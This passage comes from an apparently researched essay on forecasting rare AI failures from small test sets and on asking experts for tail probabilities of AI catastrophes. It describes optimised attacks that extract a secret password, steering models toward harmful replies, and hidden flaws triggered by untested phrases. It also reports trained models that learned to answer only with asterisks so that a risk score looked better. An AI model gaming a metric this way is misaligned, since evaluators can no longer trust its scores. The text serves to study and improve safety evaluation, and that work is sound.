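In one experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum told a model to keep a password secret and then tried to extract it. Only 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that software had optimised to break the model, so a random test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none, but a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

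The forecasts were also too low on prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum gave 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, to 11 open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They based the risk score on the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For each model, the forecast from 44 test prompts was too low at one or more deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the actual highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size.

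Those figures make the method look worse than it would on average, because 44 prompts is a very small test and each model is shown at its own worst size. The method can also forecast too high. Schwarzer and Niekum applied it to five other scores on WildChat conversations, including the length and toxicity of replies, with 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 in deployment. The average forecast was too high for four of the five. They suspect that some of these scores have a ceiling and that the fitted line continues past it, which would make it predict extreme values that can't occur.

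### Training a model to have a predictable tail

An analyst can't correct a forecast for a kind of prompt she has never seen, so Schwarzer and Niekum tried changing the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, used the test scores to forecast the highest deployment scores, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

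A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one trial with the password game, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk score. With this safeguard, training cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, which shrinks a typical miss roughly eightfold. Simply training the model to leak less and correcting the forecasts afterwards each cut the squared error by less than a factor of six.

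On the toxic prompts, a gentler version, designed to change the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 overall and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. That cut in squared error reduces a typical miss by a factor of only 1.8. In one set, which Schwarzer and Niekum chose to show a large initial error, the forecast for a small Qwen model was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low before training (a factor of about 60) and within 0.3 orders of magnitude afterwards (a factor of two).

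In earlier runs on the toxic prompts, the risk score was based only on how a reply began, and the trained models learned to begin every reply with asterisks. The forecasts became more accurate, but most of the replies checked contained only asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those runs as evidence that the method works on natural prompts, and they recommend checking trained models with measurements not used in training. In the password game, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of several models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies and the trained model in none, so the training hadn't just moved the leaks to later in the reply.

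### Failures of a kind the test never included

Training of this sort needs a large set of scored prompts that already contains the rare kinds, so it can't help with a danger that nobody has thought to include. Two models could give identical replies to every prompt in a test even if one of them had a hidden flaw that only an untested phrase triggers. Their failure counts, risk scores and fitted lines would be identical, so they would look the same in any reporting format. Even a test that closely resembles deployment overall isn't enough. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost indistinguishable by standard statistical measures and still have an arbitrarily large gap between their highest scores in a big enough deployment.

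Real failures do cluster this way. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave language models about 100,000 variants of each of several school arithmetic problems. On a problem about juggling balls, one model made about 82% of its mistakes when a particular fraction was 2/7. A test that left out 2/7 would have missed those mistakes.

### Importance sampling

Extrapolation avoids having to observe the failures. Importance sampling takes the opposite approach, making failures common and then correcting for having done so. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more readily, sample k replies x from the altered version, and estimate the original model's failure probability as

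(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if a reply is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the original model's probability of giving that reply, and q(x) is the altered model's. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the original model's replies is harmful, and the altered model is a thousand times more likely to give each harmful reply, so 1 in 10 of its replies is harmful. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful, and each counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. The original model would have only a 5% chance of producing a harmful reply in 500 tries. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

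Kim and colleagues instead concentrate on questions that a model tends to get wrong, which in the best case cut the number of runs needed by a factor of 156. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages. For example, they find replies in the longest tenth, then the longest tenth of those, and multiply the probabilities. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

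These methods estimate the failure rate directly, whereas Jones and colleagues have to extrapolate along a line. Direct estimates are therefore preferable when an evaluator can produce the failure safely and easily, but often she can't. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that importance sampling has to find actual inputs that cause the failure, and if it finds none, the estimate will probably be zero. Kim and colleagues had to leave out combinations of model and problem with too few observed failures. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test.

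### From harmful replies to harm

All these methods estimate how a system will behave on inputs like those in the test, or on a specified set of artificial inputs. But the inputs can change after release, because people who want to misuse a model will change their prompts when the first attempts fail, and ordinary users will find new uses for a more capable model.

An analyst could forecast a model's replies perfectly and still know little about the damage they cause. The risk score measures how likely a failure is, not how bad it would be. Jones and colleagues' sentence about chlorine gas names household products and is easy to find elsewhere, so a high probability of that reply adds little danger. The 1,300 harmful replies from system A might all go to curious people, or one might help somebody release a pathogen. To estimate the probability that the replies cause more than $1 billion in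 damage, an analyst would also need to know who asks, how many of those people can act on the answer, what they could have done without it and how much damage each success would do. SaferAI's models of cyberattacks multiply factors of this kind, and a forecast from test scores could supply at most one of them.

However, that one factor is unusually easy to check. Williams and colleagues run the same measurements on real conversations after a model's release and compare the results with their predictions. A developer who did this for the highest risk scores could test within weeks whether the forecasts are calibrated in the tail. The developer could also refit the line as more prompts are scored, which would shorten the extrapolation needed for each new forecast.

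## Asking for probabilities at rising thresholds

Test scores can't show how much harm a failure would do, so an analyst still needs someone's judgement about the worst outcomes. The analyst can ask for exceedance probabilities at several rising levels of harm. After the first level, each probability is conditional on the outcome having passed the level before.

### Four questions about deaths

Suppose an expert is thinking about the deadliest event that AI will cause by a fixed date. The second column of the table shows her beliefs, which are invented for this example, and the last column shows her answers to the conditional questions.

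| Deaths | Chance of exceeding this level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | How likely are more than 10,000 deaths? | 5% |
| 1 million | 1% | If more than 10,000 die, how likely are more than 1 million deaths? | 20% |
| 100 million | 0.2% | If more than 1 million die, how likely are more than 100 million deaths? | 20% |
| Everyone (8 billion) | 0.05% | If more than 100 million die, how likely is it that everyone dies? | 25% |

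Multiplying the forecaster's four answers gives her original estimate of 0.05%. She never has to enter a number below 5%, so a format that accepts only whole percentages or sets a minimum probability doesn't distort her estimate.

Her answers also put limits on the expected number of deaths. The table counts each band first at its lower edge and then at its upper edge.

| Deaths | Probability | Expected deaths, lower edge | Expected deaths, upper edge |
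|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 1 million | 4% | 400 | 40,000 |
| 1 million to 100 million | 0.8% | 8,000 | 800,000 |
| 100 million to almost everyone | 0.15% | 150,000 | 12 million |
| Everyone | 0.05% | 4 million | 4 million |
| Total | 5% | 4.2 million | 16.8 million |

Extinction accounts for 96% of expected deaths at the lower edges but only 24% at the upper edges, because the band below it could contribute up to 12 million. That band is therefore the best place for a fifth question. If she thinks half of the events that kill more than 100 million people would kill more than a billion, the range for the total narrows to between 4.6 and 9.8 million.

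Other formats would record much less of what she believes:

| Format | Her answers | Expected deaths, lower edges |
|---|---|---|
| Four thresholds | 5%, 1%, 0.2%, 0.05% | 4.2 million |
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | Two small numbers, then 10,000 deaths | 500 |
| Bins, with "over 1 million" at the top | 95%, 4%, 1% | 10,400 |
| Four thresholds, whole percentages | 5%, 1%, 0%, 0% | 10,400 |
| The same, if she avoids zero | 5%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 80 million |

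The highest of the three percentiles is 10,000 deaths, and a PERT curve through it would end at 22,000 or earlier. The 1% in the top bin is consistent with anything from 10,000 to 80 million expected deaths. The survey by Saeri and colleagues starts its catastrophic level at the same number of deaths as the top bin. Rounding the forecaster's probabilities to whole percentages would either reduce those for her two highest thresholds to zero or raise her chance of extinction 20-fold.

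Accurate percentiles can still miss the tail. *Bayesian prior elicitation and selection for extreme values* (2017) describes an expert who estimated three percentiles for rainfall on the wettest day of the year in Corsica. The highest was the 75th, which the expert put at 150 mm. This was about right, since 8 of the 29 yearly records (28%) were higher. But the largest record was 316 mm, and the expert's percentiles didn't show how likely that much rain was.

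European climate losses show why higher thresholds need separate questions. When Pacifici and colleagues considered losses above a moderate threshold, their 95% interval ran from €1.4 billion to €17 billion, which made the record loss of €35 billion look implausible. That loss looked plausible when they considered only losses above much higher thresholds, which averaged from €5.5 billion to €26.7 billion.

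Surveys about AI have come close to this format. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median expert probability of 62% that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median probability of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by then was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The higher death toll is about 16 million times the lower one, and the institute reports no threshold between them. Most of the experts' probability could therefore be for events that kill 50 people, events that kill 50 million, or events that kill nobody but cause $100 billion in damage.

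### Coles and Tawn's rainfall questions

Hydrologists have used a similar series of questions since the 1990s. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Extreme Rainfall Data*, Coles and Tawn (1996) combined rainfall records from one gauge in south-west England with the beliefs of an expert, Duncan Reed. Colman (2024) describes the method in detail in *Prior distributions for Bayesian inference about extremes* and repeats it on a nearly identical set of records.

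Coles and Tawn fixed the probabilities and asked for amounts of rain, so theirs was a quantile format. The 10-year, 100-year and 1,000-year levels are the daily rainfalls with a 10%, 1% and 0.1% chance of being exceeded in any year. Reed gave the 10-year level and then the size of each step up, with two figures for each to show how unsure he was.

| Quantity | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
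| 10-year level | 59 mm | 72 mm |
| Step from the 10-year to the 100-year level | 43 mm | 70 mm |
| Step from the 100-year to the 1,000-year level | 100 mm | 120 mm |

Coles and Tawn used steps because beliefs about the levels themselves are closely linked. Anyone who raises the 100-year level has to keep the 1,000-year level above it, which may mean raising it too. Coles and Tawn fitted a separate gamma distribution to each row and assumed the three rows were independent.

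Extreme value theory then connects the rows. If p is the yearly chance of exceeding a level, the level is

q(p) = μ + (σ/ξ) × [(−log(1 − p))^(−ξ) − 1]

where μ sets the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. Three levels determine the three unknowns, and software can solve for them numerically, as R Documentation's *rprior_quant {revdbayes}* describes. The ratio of the second step to the first is close to 10^ξ. Equal steps would mean an exponential tail. Reed's second step was 2.3 times his first, which implies a ξ of about 0.37 and a tail index α of about 2.7. He had described a heavy tail in millimetres without having to think about ξ.

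Finally, Coles and Tawn updated these beliefs with the recorded rainfall above 40 mm. Reed had answered without consulting the gauge's records, so the update didn't count the same evidence twice. His answers changed the estimates little within the range of the data. Beyond that range, they raised the estimates and made them much less uncertain. No 1,000-year record exists to show whether the estimates also became more accurate.

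Reed also gave 30-year, 300-year and 3,000-year levels, which Coles and Tawn held back to check their curve. In Colman's recalculation, the curve matched Reed's 30-year and 300-year medians to within 2 mm. At 3,000 years it gave 296 mm, and the original paper's curve gave 351 mm, compared with Reed's 260 mm. Fitting the curve to the check answers would have lowered ξ to about 0.27 and the 10,000-year level from 435 mm to about 360 mm, so the choice of questions affects the tail even when one careful expert answers all of them.

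The method also works with fixed levels. According to R Documentation's *prior {evdbayes}*, software for this kind of analysis lets users enter their beliefs about the ratios between probabilities at chosen levels. In the AI example, those ratios are the conditional answers of 20%, 20% and 25%.

### Quantiles or probabilities

The best recent comparison of probability and quantile formats favours quantiles. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, presented in 2024, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate. In the probability format, participants divided 100% among bins. In the quantile format, they gave the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles.

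| Measure of reliability | Quantiles | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and fifth forecasting surveys | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Share of the variation in those two surveys' scores that the three surveys in between could explain | 66% | 17% |

Quantile scores were therefore much better at identifying consistently good forecasters. This doesn't show that quantile forecasts were more accurate, because each format had its own scoring rule. In simulations, Zhu and colleagues also found that scores in the bin format bunch together when the outcome is close to what people expected, which makes good and bad forecasters harder to tell apart. The quantile format confused some participants, who gave percentiles in the wrong order.

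The comparison is also a limited guide to catastrophes because it used ordinary quantities and stopped at the 95th percentile. To state her beliefs as quantiles, the AI expert would have to give the 99th, 99.8th and 99.95th percentiles. Her tail is so heavy (α is around 0.35 between 10,000 and 1 million deaths) that halving a probability multiplies the matching death toll by about seven. Fixed thresholds avoid this problem, so they seem better for the far tail, although quantiles may be better for choosing whom to ask.

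### Do more thresholds inflate the answers?

A long list of levels can raise small probabilities through partition dependence, the tendency to pull answers toward an equal share for each option. The conditional form should reduce this problem because its answers are already closer to an equal share. The table applies the earlier formula to her 0.05%, with a one-tenth weight on equal shares.

| Format | Stated chance that everyone dies | Overstatement |
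|---|---|---|
| Five bins | 2.0% | 41 times |
| A separate yes-or-no question about extinction | 5.0% | 101 times |
| Four conditional questions | 0.14% | 2.8 times |

This assumes the pull is equally strong in all three formats, which an experiment would have to check. If it is, adding levels to a conditional chain could help. Splitting a 20% step into two steps of about 45% leaves each answer so close to one-half that the pull almost disappears. But Colman warns that experts get tired and start to anchor on their earlier answers, so the chain has to be short.

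Errors also multiply along a chain. If all four answers are 1.5 times too high, the final probability is five times too high. If the errors are instead independent and typically that size, they partly cancel, and the final probability is typically off by a factor of a little over two.

An older survey shows how direct answers can bunch together. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked participants at a 2008 conference for the chance that superintelligent AI would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone by 2100. The medians were 10%, 5% and 5%. Taken literally, the last two figures imply that an AI that killed at least a billion people would be certain to kill everyone. Some participants may have believed that, and others may have reached the smallest number they felt comfortable writing. A conditional question would have shown which. Group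 medians also don't have to be consistent with each other in the way one person's answers do.

### Can a chain leave out routes to disaster?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that multiplying probabilities along a path to catastrophe can give the wrong result. Its three probabilities are all conditional on the same catastrophe, so multiplying them is correct only if they are independent of one another given that catastrophe. With rising death tolls, the multiplication is exact because every event that kills 100 million people also kills 1 million, and each probability is conditional on the previous threshold having been reached.

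The expert can still leave out a route to catastrophe when she answers. Suppose she gives infrastructure failures a 4% chance of killing more than 10,000 people, and thinks 1% of those failures would kill more than a million. She gives engineered pandemics a 1% chance of killing more than 10,000, and thinks 96% of those would kill more than a million. By these estimates, a catastrophe that kills more than 10,000 people has a 20% chance of killing more than a million. But when asked about "more than 10,000 deaths", she may think only of the more common infrastructure failures, and then she would answer 1%, which is 20 times too low. Asking her to list the main causes at each threshold before she answers might prevent this.

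A scale of deaths from a single event can't record some harms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people could permanently lose control over their future through gradual institutional change, without any single catastrophe. Estimating the probability of that outcome requires a separate question.

### Do numbers far below 1% mean anything?

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) says AI risk has no historical precedents "or even close analogies" from which to set probabilities. Even experts with good data distrust estimates of the far tail. Reed told Colman in 2023 that he wouldn't trust a single-site analysis for return periods beyond about twice the length of the site's record ("30 years fine, 300 years not").

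Colman's experiment gives a little evidence on how stable such judgements are. He asked Rod Rainey, an offshore engineer, about extreme waves in the Gulf of Alaska. In 2022, Rainey said the 10-year wave height couldn't be more than 25 metres. Twenty months later, without reviewing his first answers, he said 19 metres. Colman had changed some of the questions, so the format may explain part of the difference.

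Rainey's second set of answers was also impossible at first. He gave equal chances to 13–15, 15–17 and 17–19 metres but put the single most likely height at 16, which would make the
middle range more likely than the other two. He noticed the problem during the session and corrected it. Since a mathematically trained expert made this mistake about a 10-year wave, an anonymous survey about extinction will need at least an automatic check for such errors.

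These doubts make 0.05% a rough figure, but the question is still worth asking. An analyst who stops at 1 million deaths has to substitute her own assumption about higher death tolls for the expert's. It is better to ask how unsure the expert is, as Coles and Tawn did. If the expert considers 0.005%, 0.05% and 0.5% equally plausible, the average is 0.185%, which raises the expected deaths from extinction from 4 million to about 15 million. The range also shows readers that the 0.05% figure could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

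### Scenarios with estimated losses

Conditional questions rely on the expert to think of the ways a disaster could grow. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose an organised way to find them:

1. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe that has never happened, including the decisions that could have stopped it.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and the losses it would cause.
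3. The first group combines these estimates with those for real events, publishes the results and writes another story.

In one of their examples, AI helps a terrorist make a nerve agent and spread it on New York subway trains carrying 5,000 people. They keep the two groups separate so that the underwriters can give a frightening but implausible story a very low probability.

Carpenter and colleagues reason that if an imagined type of disaster happens λ times a year and costs ξ on average, it adds λ × ξ to expected yearly losses. An analyst who studies only past events and notices only a share π of this risk underestimates losses by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. But they measure this shortfall against the underwriters' own estimates, so the argument assumes that the underwriters are right on average. If the underwriters gave 1 in 1,000 for each of 50 scenarios with a true probability of 1 in 100,000,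 the total would be about 5% instead of 0.05%. Carpenter and colleagues do consider overanxious underwriters, and they acknowledge that writers may favour dramatic or familiar stories. They also warn that published scenarios could help attackers, and that a misaligned AI might choose a method nobody had imagined.

The US Treasury already runs part of such a procedure for terrorism. Each year it sends insurers an invented attack and asks what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI. It reports that at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond and that the whole terrorism insurance programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. These figures are good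 evidence that the exercise is practical, but they don't show that the estimates are accurate, since the attacks haven't happened. Insurers are also asked to estimate losses in the scenario, so the exercise doesn't test the harder task of estimating probabilities.

An analyst could also use scenarios to check the threshold answers, by adding up the probabilities of all the separate scenarios that kill more than a million people. If the total is 0.3% and the expert's direct answer was 1%, either the list is missing scenarios with a combined probability of 0.7% or her 1% is too high. She can then say which she thinks it is.

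Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues suggest that language models could help write the stories, but they don't report testing this. Models might also check an expert's answers, mainly by comparing her probabilities with her written reasons, since simple software can already confirm that the probabilities fall as the death toll rises. But a model may not do this reliably, because in the hyperinflation forecasts a model's own reasons and numbers didn't match.

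### Tested and untested advice

Experiments support accepting small decimals, being wary of long lists of categories, and using quantile questions to find consistently good forecasters. The case for four other practices still depends mostly on arithmetic and on examples such as Reed's rainfall estimates: asking conditional questions about catastrophes, asking for a range around each answer, listing causes first, and checking the total against scenarios. These precautions are sensible and take little effort, but survey designers who adopt them should state that they are untested for forecasting catastrophes.

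Researchers could test the conditional format on disasters with long records. They could randomly assign people to use bins, direct threshold questions or a conditional chain to estimate the chance that next year's deadliest earthquake will kill more than 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 people. They could then compare the estimates with historical frequencies to see which format produced the smallest errors at each threshold. For language models, they could make the same comparison using simulated worlds.
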